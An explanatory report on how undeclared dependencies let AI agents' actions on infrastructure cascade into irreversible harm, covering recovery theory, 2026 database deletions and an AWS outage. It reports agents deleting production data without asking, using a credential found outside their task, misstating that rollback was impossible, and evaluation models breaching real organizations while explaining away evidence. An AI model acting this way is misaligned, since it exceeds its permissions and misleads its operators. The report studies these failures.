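# Undeclared dependencies and irreversible cascades when AI agents act on infrastructure

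## Dependencies, cascades and actions that cannot be undone

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that uses tools to take actions, such as running commands or calling a cloud provider's interface. Companies now give agents access to live databases, cloud accounts and payment systems. These systems depend on one another, often in ways nobody has written down, so an agent that changes one can break another it never touched. Staff can repair some of this damage in seconds, but some is permanent. Whether damage can be repaired often depends less on the action itself than on what other systems did with its results before anyone noticed.

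Computer scientists were already working on this problem in the 1970s, when they tried to make groups of communicating programs recover from errors. Much of the vocabulary comes from them and from engineers who study power and telephone networks.

### A record, a bill and a payment

Suppose a pump wholesaler runs three programs. Service A keeps the order records. Service B reads new and changed records on the hour and charges the customers. Service C reads B's charges at noon and pays the supplier for the goods. At 9:10, an AI agent cleaning up the order table changes a new order from 40 pumps to 400. B charges the customer for 400 pumps at 10:00, and C pays the supplier for 400 at noon.

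No program crashed, and B and C did what their programmers intended, but the error spread through dependencies. One component has a *dependency* on another if it works correctly only when the other does. B's charges are right only if A's records are right, and C's payments are right only if B's charges are. A dependency is *declared* when someone has recorded it where whoever is about to act will see it, such as in a note at the top of the order table warning that billing reads the table hourly. Without such a note, the dependency is *undeclared* to the agent, even if the billing team has a diagram of it.

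The wrong record, wrong charge and wrong payment form a *cascade*, a sequence in which each failure causes the next. The agent had permission to edit only A, but the *blast radius* of its edit, the set of systems that one action can damage, included B, C and the customer's bank account. A *dependency map*, which shows components and the dependencies between them, would have had an arrow from A to B and another from B to C. The wholesaler could also have found these dependencies with a *stress test*, which subjects a system to a chosen shock, simulated or live, to see what fails. For example, it might have put a false order into a copy of the three services and checked what came out of C.

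To put things right, the wholesaler needs a *recovery path*, meaning the backups, tools, people and procedures that restore a system. Here it includes last night's copy of the order table and the clerk who has the supplier's phone number. An action is *irreversible* if nobody can restore the earlier state by any means available in the time that matters. The time limit matters because a refund that arrives in five days doesn't help a customer whose rent is due tomorrow. Changing a number in a table is by itself very easy to reverse. The agent's change became permanent only because B and C had acted on it, which is called *cascading irreversibility*.

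### Three kinds of undeclared dependency

Sometimes nobody knows of the dependency. For example, B might choose which records to process by when they were last edited, so that any tidying of old orders makes B charge for them again, and the programmer who wrote that rule might have left years ago. *System and Sector Interdependencies* recounts that a US commission studying infrastructure on a national scale concluded that technical complexity could let interdependencies go unrecognized until a major failure. Asking around does not uncover a dependency like this, so someone has to trigger it deliberately or wait for it to cause a failure.

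In other cases somebody knows about the dependency, but that knowledge hasn't reached the place where the actor looks. The wholesaler's finance staff know that C pays from B's charges, but the agent works from the order table's documentation, and finance never writes there. Stergiopoulos, Kotzanikolaou and colleagues (2015) describe this gap between organizations in *Time-based critical infrastructure dependency analysis for large-scale and cross-sectoral failures*. Infrastructure owners and operators typically assess the risks to their own organization, and they may be unaware of, or uninterested in, threats from the networks around them.

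An actor can also consider a dependency and wrongly rule it out. Suppose the agent finds a setting that reads "billing paused" and goes ahead because it believes B is switched off, but the setting belongs to last year's billing program. The dependency is then missing from the agent's working record because the agent removed it. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes a similar real case. A user asked Gemini CLI, a Google agent that works through typed commands, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had succeeded. It moved the files one by one to a place that did not exist, which destroyed them. Every move depended on the folder, which the agent's running record of its work wrongly listed as created. Checking that the folder existed just before the first move would have saved the files, but a better dependency map would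 not have.

### Cascade or common cause

Several systems can fail together because of a *common cause*, a single event that makes them all fail without any of them bringing down another. If A, B and C share a data center and the power goes out, all three stop, and an engineer who looks for the cause in a link from A to B will not find it there. An agent can also be a common cause. If it has credentials for all three services and follows a mistaken instruction to delete old accounts, it will damage each of them directly.

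Real incidents can combine common-cause failures with cascades. Stergiopoulos and colleagues describe a telecommunications failure in Rome in 2004, when a pipe that supplied the cooling plant of a major exchange broke and flooded the site. The water knocked out the main power supply, kept the backup generators from starting and damaged the batteries. This was a common-cause failure, because one leak disabled both the main supply and its backups. The effects then cascaded beyond the building. Fiumicino airport closed check-in, ticketing and baggage services, banks and post offices suffered delays, and the power distributor ACEA lost remote monitoring and control of its network.

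The two kinds of failure need different defenses. A second telephone route to the airport would have shortened the cascade, but it would not have protected the generators and batteries, which needed to be somewhere the water could not reach. Stergiopoulos and colleagues also list a case in between, the escalating failure, in which a disruption in one network makes an unrelated disruption in another more severe or slower to repair.

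### Why undoing can spread

Reversing an action is another action on a system that others depend on. In 1975 the Newcastle computer scientist Brian Randell named the worst version of this the domino effect. *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations* (Randell and Xu, 2025) explains that a single error could make several interacting programs lose all their ability to recover if nobody had coordinated their separate recovery strategies.

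A program can save its state periodically and, after a crash, return to the last saved state, its checkpoint. In *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues give the condition that a set of these states must meet: if one program's state includes receiving a message, the sender's state must include sending it. So if the sender returns to a point before it sent a message, the receiver must also return to a point before the message arrived.

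Suppose two programs, P and Q, save their states independently, P at 9:00 and 11:00 and Q at 8:00 and 10:00. P sends Q a message at 9:30, Q sends one to P at 10:30, and P sends another to Q at 11:30. P crashes at 11:45.

- P returns to 11:00. Its 11:30 message now counts as unsent, but Q has received it, so Q must return to 10:00.
- Q's 10:30 message now counts as unsent, but P's 11:00 state includes it, so P must return to 9:00.
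- P's 9:30 message now counts as unsent, but Q's 10:00 state includes it, so Q must return to 8:00.

P loses two and three quarter hours of work instead of the 45 minutes it should have lost, and Q, which never failed, loses three and three quarter hours. With an unlucky pattern of messages, the rollback goes back to the start.

Within a single system, the programs can coordinate their checkpoints so that a matching set always exists, or they can log every message and replay the messages to recover after a crash. Both methods need someone with authority over all the programs, but in the wholesaler's case B might belong to a billing company and C to a bank. Once two programs with no common recovery point have interacted, nobody can return both to a common earlier state. Colombo and Pace call this "interaction commitment" in *Recovery within Long Running Transactions*.

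Some receivers cannot reverse the effects of a message. A printer cannot take back a character, and a cash machine cannot recover the money it has dispensed. Elnozahy and colleagues therefore model the outside world as a special process that never rolls back. Before a system sends anything out, it must make sure that it can recover the state from which it sends, whatever fails later. Output has to wait until this is done, so a system that constantly communicates with the outside world is delayed repeatedly.

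The rule is weaker for AI agents than it looks, because the survey covers programs that fail by stopping and leaves out programs that keep running and do the wrong thing. A billing service that followed the rule exactly would save its state safely and then charge for 400 pumps. To protect against a wrong decision, the service would have to hold the charge until someone had a fair chance to find the mistake, which can take far longer than writing a checkpoint to disk.

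When an action cannot be rolled back and waiting is impractical, the remaining option is to take a second action that counteracts the first. Databases ordinarily lock the records that a transaction uses, so that other programs cannot see unfinished work and the database can discard all of it if a step fails. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) addresses transactions so long that their locks delay other work. A saga splits a long transaction into a sequence of short ones and lets other work run between them. If the sequence fails partway, the database runs compensating transactions to amend what the finished steps did. This reduces delays, but it also lets other programs read and act on results that may later be amended.

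A compensation corrects an earlier action without erasing it. Colombo and Pace point out that a bank transfer and its return leave two entries, and often a fee, in an account that would otherwise show none. In their example of an online bookshop, a refund compensates for a charge and unpacking compensates for packing. Compensations generally run in the reverse of the original order. If the shipment has gone too far to cancel, the shop can only send the customer an apology. Compensations can also fail, and the system then has to call a human operator. The University of Washington lecture slide *Compensating Transactions* lists actions that cannot be fully compensated, including certain money transfers and the firing of a missile.

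### How the cost of undoing grows

All of this applies to the pumps. Until 10:00, one command can undo the agent's edit by changing the 400 back to 40, because no other program has read the 400 yet.

From 10:00 the error is much harder to undo. Putting the 40 back now leaves a charge for 400 pumps with no matching order, the same inconsistency as a message that was received but never sent. The wholesaler has to refund the difference, perhaps pay a card fee, and explain the mistake to the customer. It also has to finish before noon or hold C back. Suppose the technician who spots the error at 10:30 knows only about A. The technician corrects the table, checks it and closes the ticket. At noon C pays for 400 pumps. The undeclared dependency has caused harm both when the agent acted and when the technician tried to repair the damage.

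After noon the wholesaler can no longer undo the payment on its own. The supplier has the money and may already have spent some of it on castings. A friendly supplier might send it back, but a recovery path that depends on someone else's goodwill is unreliable.

The mistake became harder to correct in two jumps that morning, first when B read the record and then when C paid. Predicting how long a mistake will stay easy to correct requires knowing who will read the result and when, and an actor with an undeclared dependency lacks that information. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI agents. It sorts effects into reversible, compensable, pausable and irreversible, and recommends that designers describe undo by its consequences as well as its command. For example, reverting a local file does not retract a release, and canceling a tool call does not remove data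 that someone has copied.

### What agents can now do to live systems

*AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) reported in December that agents now routinely book flights, move money and handle customer service, though most businesses still have a person review critical decisions. Agents also work on the infrastructure that runs such services. *From infrastructure as code to autonomous infrastructure operations* (Ross, 2026), an article on IBM's site, describes agents that set up computing resources, respond to incidents and carry out repairs. In November, Pulumi (2026), which sells software for managing cloud infrastructure, introduced agents that customers can assign to infrastructure tasks and ongoing responsibilities. IBM and Pulumi both sell products in this area, so their pages are better evidence of what agents have access to than of how well they use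 it.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates how often agents take irreversible actions. The company had its own model, Claude, classify a sample of 998,481 tool calls, the individual actions that agents take through its public interface. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 actions in a sample of this size. 73% of the calls appeared to have a human involved in some way. A larger problem is that Anthropic could judge each call only in isolation, with little view of the systems its customers had built around it. The estimate therefore covers actions that look irreversible on their own and leaves out those that become irreversible through a cascade. The change from 40 pumps to 400, for example, would very likely be classified as reversible.

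It is hard to judge whether an action can be undone, even when considering one tool at a time. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) note that permission to call a tool does not establish whether anyone can undo a mistake made with it. They sorted 536 tools into five classes of reversibility. Their draft labels differed from the tools' built-in ones for 118 of the 481 tools where they could compare the two, and a reviewer working with AI help matched their labels on only 75 of 148. Nobody has yet shown whose labels are right. In their experiments on files and databases, recovery depended on whether someone had saved the earlier state and what had changed since, which a tool's label cannot specify in advance.

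Agents are also poorly equipped to undo their own actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that rollback was the rarest capability, especially for outside effects such as a payment or a deletion. An agent has to record what a later repair would need when it acts, and few systems do this. An agent can also be wrong about whether an action can be undone. Vanlightly recounts that after an agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database, it told the owner that rollback was impossible, but the owner tried it anyway and recovered the data.

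Anyone who gives an agent permissions would like to know beforehand how much harm it could do. That requires a *bound*, which is a justified upper limit on the probability or size of a loss, with its assumptions stated. The wholesaler might argue that no wrong order can cost it more than 10,000 euros, because C refuses any larger payment. This limits the loss from one order, provided that the refusal works, the agent cannot change C's limit, and a wrong order can cost money only through C's payments. The total loss over a morning could still be much larger, since the agent could place a hundred wrong orders that each fall under the limit. An undeclared dependency also tends to be missing from the stated assumptions. Can anyone find enough of these dependencies in advance, or reduce their effects enough, for such a bound to deserve trust? The evidence includes several cases from 2026 in which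 coding agents deleted production databases, and a longer record of failures without AI agents, from blackouts to runaway trading.

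## Coding agents that deleted production databases in 2026

In 2026, coding agents, which write software and run commands for developers, deleted several production databases. A production database holds the live data of a running service, such as a company's bookings or a school's homework. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) covers 199 incidents with AI agents, 67 of which involved coding agents, more than any other kind. Data loss was the most common harm among the 72 incidents in real use, with 32 cases. Two database owners have described the deletions in enough detail to show which dependencies the agent missed, who knew about them, and how the data was recovered.

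### DataTalks.Club

Alexey Grigorev runs the platform where students in DataTalks.Club's online courses submit homework and projects. On the evening of 26 February, he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a different website to Amazon's cloud. He later published an hour-by-hour account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, under the name alexeyondata.

The agent worked through Terraform, a program that builds cloud infrastructure from a written description. An engineer lists the servers, networks and databases that should exist, and Terraform creates whatever is missing. It records what it has built in a *state file*, which links each entry in the description to a real cloud resource. The command `terraform plan` lists the changes needed, `terraform apply` makes them, and `terraform destroy` deletes everything in the state file. Depending on which state file is in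 the folder, the destroy command can therefore remove a few test servers or all the infrastructure a business runs on.

The course platform already ran on infrastructure that Terraform managed. Claude Code advised Grigorev to keep the new website separate from it, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The deletion then took four steps:

1. At about 10 p.m., Grigorev had the agent run `plan` and `apply` on his new computer. The state file was still on his old one, so Terraform behaved as if nothing existed and began building a second copy of the platform. He saw a suspiciously long list of new resources and stopped the command partway.
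2. He told the agent to find the duplicates with Amazon's own command-line tool and delete only those.
3. While it worked, he copied the Terraform folder from his old computer, including the state file, and pointed the agent to the archive so that it could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the older one, which listed the whole production platform. Grigorev did not notice the swap.
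4. The agent reported that it could not finish the cleanup this way and would run `terraform destroy`, since Terraform had created the resources and could remove them more cleanly. That sounded logical to Grigorev, so he did not stop it.

Terraform normally shows what it is about to destroy and waits for someone to type "yes", but this command ran with automatic approval. At about 11 p.m. it deleted the database, the network, the load balancers and the machines that ran the service.

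Grigorev looked for the snapshot, a copy of the database that Amazon's service made every night at 2 a.m. The event log listed it, but he could not open it. Around midnight he upgraded his support plan, which added about 10% to his cloud bill. Amazon's staff told him that the deletion request had covered everything, including the snapshots. By about 12:30 a.m. they had also found a copy that did not appear in his console. An internal team had to restore it. The database was back 24 hours after the deletion, and its table of course answers alone held 1,943,200 rows.

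The agent's `destroy` command had an undeclared dependency on the state file in place, which determined what it deleted. Grigorev knew that the archive described production, and the agent's session contained the step that had made the archived file the live one, but nobody connected the two facts. The snapshots also had an undeclared dependency, because they lasted only as long as the database did. Amazon knew this, but Grigorev, who was counting on the snapshots, did not expect them to disappear too.

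The loss was reversible because a hidden copy of the data existed, but for about an hour and a half Grigorev had no way to know that. He could not list or restore the copy himself, and he writes that without it the data from older courses would have been lost permanently. If he had tried the day before to estimate the most he could lose, he could not have counted on a backup he had never heard of.

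### PocketOS

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It stored its database on a *volume*, or virtual disk, at the cloud provider Railway. On Friday 24 April, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them.

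In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS founder Crane writes that the agent found mismatched credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume. This required a token, a string of characters that works as a password for programs, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane says nobody there knew it could also delete volumes. The agent sent Railway a single delete request, and Railway's programming interface did not ask for confirmation. The whole episode took nine seconds. The volume held production data, and deleting it also erased the backups Crane could see, because Railway stored them on the same volume. The newest copy he could restore was three months old.

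On Saturday morning, drivers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Restoring the old backup got the companies working again, but those that had signed up since January were missing from PocketOS's database. The payment processor Stripe still had them on file and kept billing them. Crane expected reconciling the two sets of records to take weeks.

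More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. It later did, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces Crane's announcement of 27 April, in which he thanked God for the recovery. According to Railway's account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company keeps offsite "disaster backups" for events such as a data center failure, whether or not a customer has set up backups. The agent used an old interface that also made backups look unavailable on the customer's screen.

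The database was recoverable all along, but restoring it could not give a rental company back the hours it had spent on emergency paperwork that Saturday. Anyone restoring Friday's database would presumably also have had to merge in whatever customers had entered over the weekend, so the delay made even a complete recovery more work.

### What Railway had already written down

If the agent or Crane had deleted the volume through Railway's dashboard, they would have had 48 hours to undo it. Through the programming interface they had none. The chance of an undo depended on which route the request took, and this dependency was undeclared only to PocketOS and its agent. Railway had put the relevant facts in several places:

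- In Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API*, the instructions for deleting a volume warned that this would permanently remove it and all its data.
- Railway's *Backups* had a line near the bottom, in a list of caveats: "Wiping a volume deletes all backups."
- Abdelwahab, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, had advertised the 48-hour grace period for volumes some months earlier. The program code in the same post deleted a volume at once if the request did not ask for a delay, but a reader who skipped the code would have come away thinking that every deletion could be undone.

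Railway's staff had very probably also explained the difference to another customer. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) asked for help on Railway's forum after deleting a production volume on 13 April, 11 days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replied that the programming interface deletes immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. The forum shows only an approximate date for the reply, but the employee described immediate deletion as the current behavior, so the reply came before Railway changed the policy at the end of April.

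It is also unclear whether "permanent" in that thread meant that the data could not be recovered. The employee did not mention disaster backups, which might have made recovery possible if they covered this volume too. The thread closed automatically with no sign of a recovery. PocketOS got its data back after Crane had alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes and published a widely read post. If recovery depends on a customer attracting enough attention, it is a poor basis for bounding the damage.

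Crane and Railway disagree about whether a token's powers could be restricted. Crane writes that they could not, and that every token was in effect a master key. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but concedes that the setup process did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest option gave a token more access than the work required. On either account, the domain token had an undeclared permission that Railway knew about but the token's owner did not.

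When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging, which was wrong. It said it had not checked whether other environments shared the volume or read Railway's documentation. A better dependency map would have helped only if the agent had consulted it.

Railway's *Changelog #0288* (1 May 2026) announced that volumes deleted through the API would now also be held for 48 hours. Delayed deletion is a general safeguard, but it has drawbacks, and one appeared within months. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon complained that Railway's tools reported a volume as deleted while it was still there. A 48-hour hold that the tools didn't mention would look like this to a user who hadn't heard of it.

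### Amazon's Kiro incident

An earlier case is harder to judge because Amazon disputes what caused it. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* relies on four people familiar with the matter. They said that in mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, let the company's coding agent Kiro make certain changes to a live system. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a service that customers use to examine their cloud costs was interrupted for 13 hours. Employees told the newspaper that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people operating them, and that the engineers had not required a second person's approval, which they normally would have.

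Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. It attributed the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role that gave too much access, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer in one of 39 regions, and Amazon said it had received no customer inquiries about it. In the rebuttal, Amazon did not say whether Kiro carried out the deletion. The two accounts of the December incident differ mostly about what to call the cause.

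Amazon contradicts the newspaper more directly about a second reported incident. It called the claim that the incident had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in the company.

Neither account mentions lost data or names a dependency that the agent overlooked, so the Kiro incident is mainly evidence about permissions and approvals. Amazon responded by requiring peer review for access to production systems. A later incident at Amazon is more relevant to dependencies, although no agent took the action. Amazon said in March that, in one of a run of outages on its shopping site, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026) gives a reason not to treat Amazon's count of AI-related outages as final. It cites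 a CNBC report that an internal document first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that someone removed the reference before the meeting to discuss the incidents.

### Tests that nobody had isolated

Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills in exercises against fictional targets. These exercises are harmless only if the test environment has no connection to the outside world. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that environments built by its partner Irregular had been connected to the internet by mistake. Neither company knew about this undeclared dependency. The models had been told that they had no internet access, and three of them gained unauthorized access to real organizations. In one case, a harmful software package that a model had published stayed online for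 about an hour, and 15 outside systems ran it, including one at a security company that the model had not targeted. The two affected organizations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed anything.

Anthropic first regarded these incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models mistook real systems for part of the simulation. By September, it had found a fourth incident and withdrawn that explanation. The models had seen considerable evidence that they were on the real internet, and the company concluded that they had interpreted it in whatever way let them continue and had been reckless about possible harm. The model that published the package, Claude Mythos 5, kept taking harmful actions in reruns even when researchers made the evidence clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Opus 4.7, recognized that its target was a real company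 but assumed the company was part of the exercise.

Anthropic also wrote that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. The same caution applies to what Crane calls the PocketOS agent's "confession". The agent wrote it afterward and on request, so it is weak evidence of why the agent skipped checks. It is good evidence of which checks the agent skipped, because Crane could compare that part with the record of the agent's actions.

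### What agents add to ordinary operator error

Amazon could make the same defense in all of these cases, that a careless engineer with the same access could have done the same damage. Gizmodo agreed that a person could have made the error at Amazon, but replied that a person hadn't. That reply matters only if agents make such errors more often than people do, or make errors that people wouldn't.

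Amazon has a point about the size of the damage. A provider carries out a valid delete request no matter who sent it. For part of their study, *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) used a script instead of an AI agent to apply 22 typical mistakes to four database systems. With the vendors' recommended minimum backups in place, every loss of the rows they were tracking could be undone. They note that at DataTalks.Club, at PocketOS and in the 2025 Replit deletion, the agent's instructions did not stop it, and a layer the agent could not reach saved the data.

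But the choice of model also mattered. In the other part of the study, small AI models worked on ordinary tasks with hidden hazards. On default settings, the share of trials with permanent data loss ranged from zero to 15% depending on the database system, and from 3.0% to 16.8% depending on the model. More than half of the losses involved only a backup copy of a table, which agents removed while tidying up or freeing space. The study's design contributed to some of these losses, because one task told the agent to remove everything not on a list, and the list omitted the backup.

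The closest human comparison is a post on Railway's forum by a customer who lost a volume on 13 April. The customer wrote "I deleted the wrong one" and mentioned no agent, so it looks as if a person lost the volume through the same command. But that customer had meant to delete a volume and picked the wrong one, whereas nobody at PocketOS had asked for a deletion. The agent ran into a login problem in staging, searched for another credential, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a volume without asking anyone. A human developer might do that too, but it would take more than carelessness.

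Kaya and colleagues saw agents take a similar step. They planted an administrator's credential in a table and gave the agents limited permissions. Agents used the credential in 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly after the database had refused a request. Only two models used it, and they did so in nearly a quarter of the 104 trials in which they came across it. These were small models, far weaker than the one at PocketOS, and the rate for stronger models could be higher or lower.

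Other experiments measure how often agents do more than they were asked. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on harmless requests, such as tidying a folder that contained the only copy of some production passwords. A run counted as overeager if the agent took an action the user had not authorized. Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of the paired scenarios when the request didn't state what it could touch, and in none when it did. The product around the model had an even larger effect. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, and the other three products in 5.4% to 27.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the product. *SNARE* (2026) found overeager behavior in 19.51% of harmless tasks across combinations of four agents and five models. Both benchmarks use scenarios designed to provoke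 overeager behavior, so these are not rates for everyday work. Neither tested people on the same tasks, so the results don't show how much worse an agent is than a careless human.

The agent at DataTalks.Club showed better judgment than Grigorev in advising against mixing the two projects, but it contributed to the deletion in a different way, because using it split the work between two parties. If Grigorev had unpacked the archive and typed the destroy command himself, he would have known that he had just put production's state file in place. He would also have had to read past Terraform's list of what it was about to delete. Because he delegated both steps, he approved a plan that sounded right without knowing about the state file. Nolan points out that Claude Code can ask permission before certain actions, and that some developers let it run without asking because this saves time.

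People also miss dependencies, but agents seem prone to it. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that coding agents tended to act before inspecting the code around their task. For example, when told to delete an irrelevant file, they did not check which other files used it and deleted the wrong one. Railway argued in its changelog that people hesitate before a dangerous command, while an agent just makes the next call. Railway had an interest in saying this, because its own interface had accepted the request without requiring confirmation. The test incidents are better evidence, because Anthropic's judgment about them did not serve its own interests. Anthropic judged that a human participant would probably have realized this was no longer an exercise, given how much Claude Mythos 5 had to do to publish its package.

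Agents can also be worse than people at reporting damage they cause, which matters when other systems are about to act on a mistake. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined reports of agents damaging users' files. In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. The true share may be lower, because people are more likely to write a report when an agent has behaved badly. The experiments by Kaya and colleagues avoid this selection bias. In at least 20% of the trials where the agent caused damage, it left no usable account, mostly because it ran out of permitted steps before it could report. Grigorev learned of his loss because his website went down. The pump wholesaler's staff would have had no such warning, because an order for 400 pumps would not stop any program from running.

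## Computing outages: Amazon's cloud in October 2025 and many organizations in November 2026

Late on 19 October 2025, part of Amazon's cloud began to fail, and it took more than 14 hours to recover. The fault was in ordinary automation, the fixed programs that keep a large service running, not in an AI agent. But like some of the agents that deleted databases, this automation deleted something still in use because it relied on outdated information. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* gives an almost minute-by-minute timeline in Pacific time.

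### How the automation deleted a live record

Amazon divides its cloud into regions, each with its own data centers, so that a failure in one should not spread to the others. The October 2025 fault began in Northern Virginia, which InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* calls Amazon's most popular region. It affected DynamoDB, a database service that customers and many of Amazon's own services depend on.

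A program that wants to use DynamoDB first looks up its name in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address directory. DNS returns the addresses of load balancers, which pass requests to the database servers. The list of addresses has to change whenever a machine fails or Amazon adds capacity. A service like DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records in each region, so Amazon updates them automatically. One program, the Planner, monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan assigning load balancers to each name. Another program, the Enactor, copies the plan into the DNS records, one name after another. Amazon runs three independent Enactors in separate locations so that updates continue if one fails.

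Before an Enactor starts on a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. When it finishes, it deletes plans that are much older than its own. On 19 October these two habits combined badly:

1. One Enactor checked its plan, found it new enough and started work, but it ran into unusual delays and had to retry several updates.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans. A second Enactor picked up one of them and quickly applied it to every name.
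3. The second Enactor began deleting old plans. At the same time, the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional name and overwrote the new plan with its old one. Its check was out of date by then, and it did not check again.
4. The second Enactor's cleanup deleted the old plan, which was now the live one. All the addresses under DynamoDB's name disappeared at once.

From 11:48 p.m., programs that looked up DynamoDB in Northern Virginia found an empty record. The deletion also left the automation in an inconsistent state that kept every Enactor from applying a newer plan, so engineers had to fix the record by hand.

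AWS calls this a race condition, an error that appears only when independent programs act in a particular order. The cleanup was safe only if no Enactor was still using an old plan. The check at the start could ensure this only if the work that followed was quick. A cleanup that refused to delete a plan still in use would have prevented the empty record. Redundancy also contributed, because a lone Enactor could not have overwritten a newer plan that another had just applied.

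Engineers traced the outage to DNS by 12:38 a.m. The outage had also broken internal tools they needed for the recovery. By 1:15, temporary fixes had repaired those tools and reconnected some internal services. Engineers restored the DNS information at 2:25, and by 2:40 customers could connect to DynamoDB again.

### Why the repair at 2:25 a.m. did not end the outage

DynamoDB's addresses were missing for a little over two and a half hours, but the outage lasted almost twelve hours more because other services had changed state in the meantime.

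EC2, which rents out virtual servers called instances that run on Amazon's physical machines, was the worst affected. A management program holds a lease on each physical machine, a temporary claim that it renews by checking the machine every few minutes. These checks needed DynamoDB, so the leases slowly ran out while DynamoDB was down. Instances already running carried on normally, but EC2 does not start new ones on a machine without a lease.

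When DynamoDB came back, the management program tried to renew leases across the whole region. There were so many that attempts timed out before they finished, and the timeouts added more attempts to the queue. AWS calls the result "congestive collapse", in which the program was working but making no progress. Engineers had no established recovery procedure for this and proceeded carefully to avoid causing further problems. After trying several remedies, they limited incoming work at 4:14 and began restarting some of the computers running the program, which emptied their queues. By 5:28 every machine had a lease again.

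New instances could now start, but many could not communicate. Another program, Network Manager, sends each new instance the settings it needs to reach other machines, and it had hours of delayed changes to work through. It was falling behind by 6:21 and returned to normal speed at 10:36.

The network delays then caused a safeguard to take working machines out of service. Amazon's Network Load Balancer service regularly tests its machines and stops using those that fail. It was now testing new instances before their network settings had arrived, so healthy machines alternately failed and passed. The service removed them from the DNS records after each failure and restored them after each pass. This switching overloaded the testing system and delayed its tests, which triggered an automatic failover that took the capacity of whole locations out of service. Some applications no longer had enough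 machines to carry their traffic. At 9:36, engineers turned off the automatic failover, and the working machines returned to service.

Other automation took steps that are normally easy to reverse. After failed health checks, it shut down servers behind Lambda, a service that runs customers' code. The automation can usually start identical servers, but that morning EC2 could not reliably supply them, so Amazon had to hold back some of Lambda's work. Lambda had enough capacity again by 11:27 a.m., but Amazon lifted the limits gradually and did not clear the backlog until 2:15 p.m. Redshift, Amazon's service for analyzing large datasets, had the same problem. When login credentials on its machines expired, automation tried to replace the machines, could not get new ones, and left customers' systems stuck halfway through a modification. Amazon gives 2:20 p.m. on 20 October as the end of the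 event, but its staff did not finish restoring these systems until 4:05 the next morning.

The shutdowns and replacements had an undeclared dependency on EC2's ability to start new servers. A label that marked "shut down a server" as reversible would have been wrong that day, although it would have been right on almost any other.

### Customers in regions that had not failed

The outage also affected companies that kept their data in other regions and could reasonably have expected to avoid it. For about an hour and a half, Redshift customers in every region could not run queries if they logged in through IAM, Amazon's service for managing identities and permissions. Redshift used IAM in Northern Virginia to look up users' groups, wherever the customer's data was, which AWS calls a defect. Customers who logged in with accounts held in Redshift itself could still run queries.

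A Redshift customer in Frankfurt would have had little chance of finding this dependency. Their dependency map might have shown Redshift in Frankfurt and nothing in Virginia, which would have matched Amazon's intended design. The dependency was in Amazon's code, but as with Railway's immediate deletions, the people relying on the service had no reason to look there. The map would also have been falsely reassuring, because choosing a second region is a standard way to limit the damage from a regional failure.

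Amazon's support site shows that a tested backup can also fail. The site switched to another region as planned, but the system it then used to look up customers' accounts returned invalid data. Amazon had designed the site to bypass that system if it didn't respond, but not if it returned invalid data, so the site locked out legitimate customers. They could not open a support case until 2:40 a.m., by which time most of them would already have wanted to.

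After the outage, Amazon switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition. It also planned to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail, to test the lease recovery process, and to limit incoming work based on the length of the queue. These measures address how this failure started and spread. Searching for other undeclared dependencies between regions is a much larger job, and Amazon promised only to keep looking for ways to avoid a similar event.

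### Failures that outlast their cause

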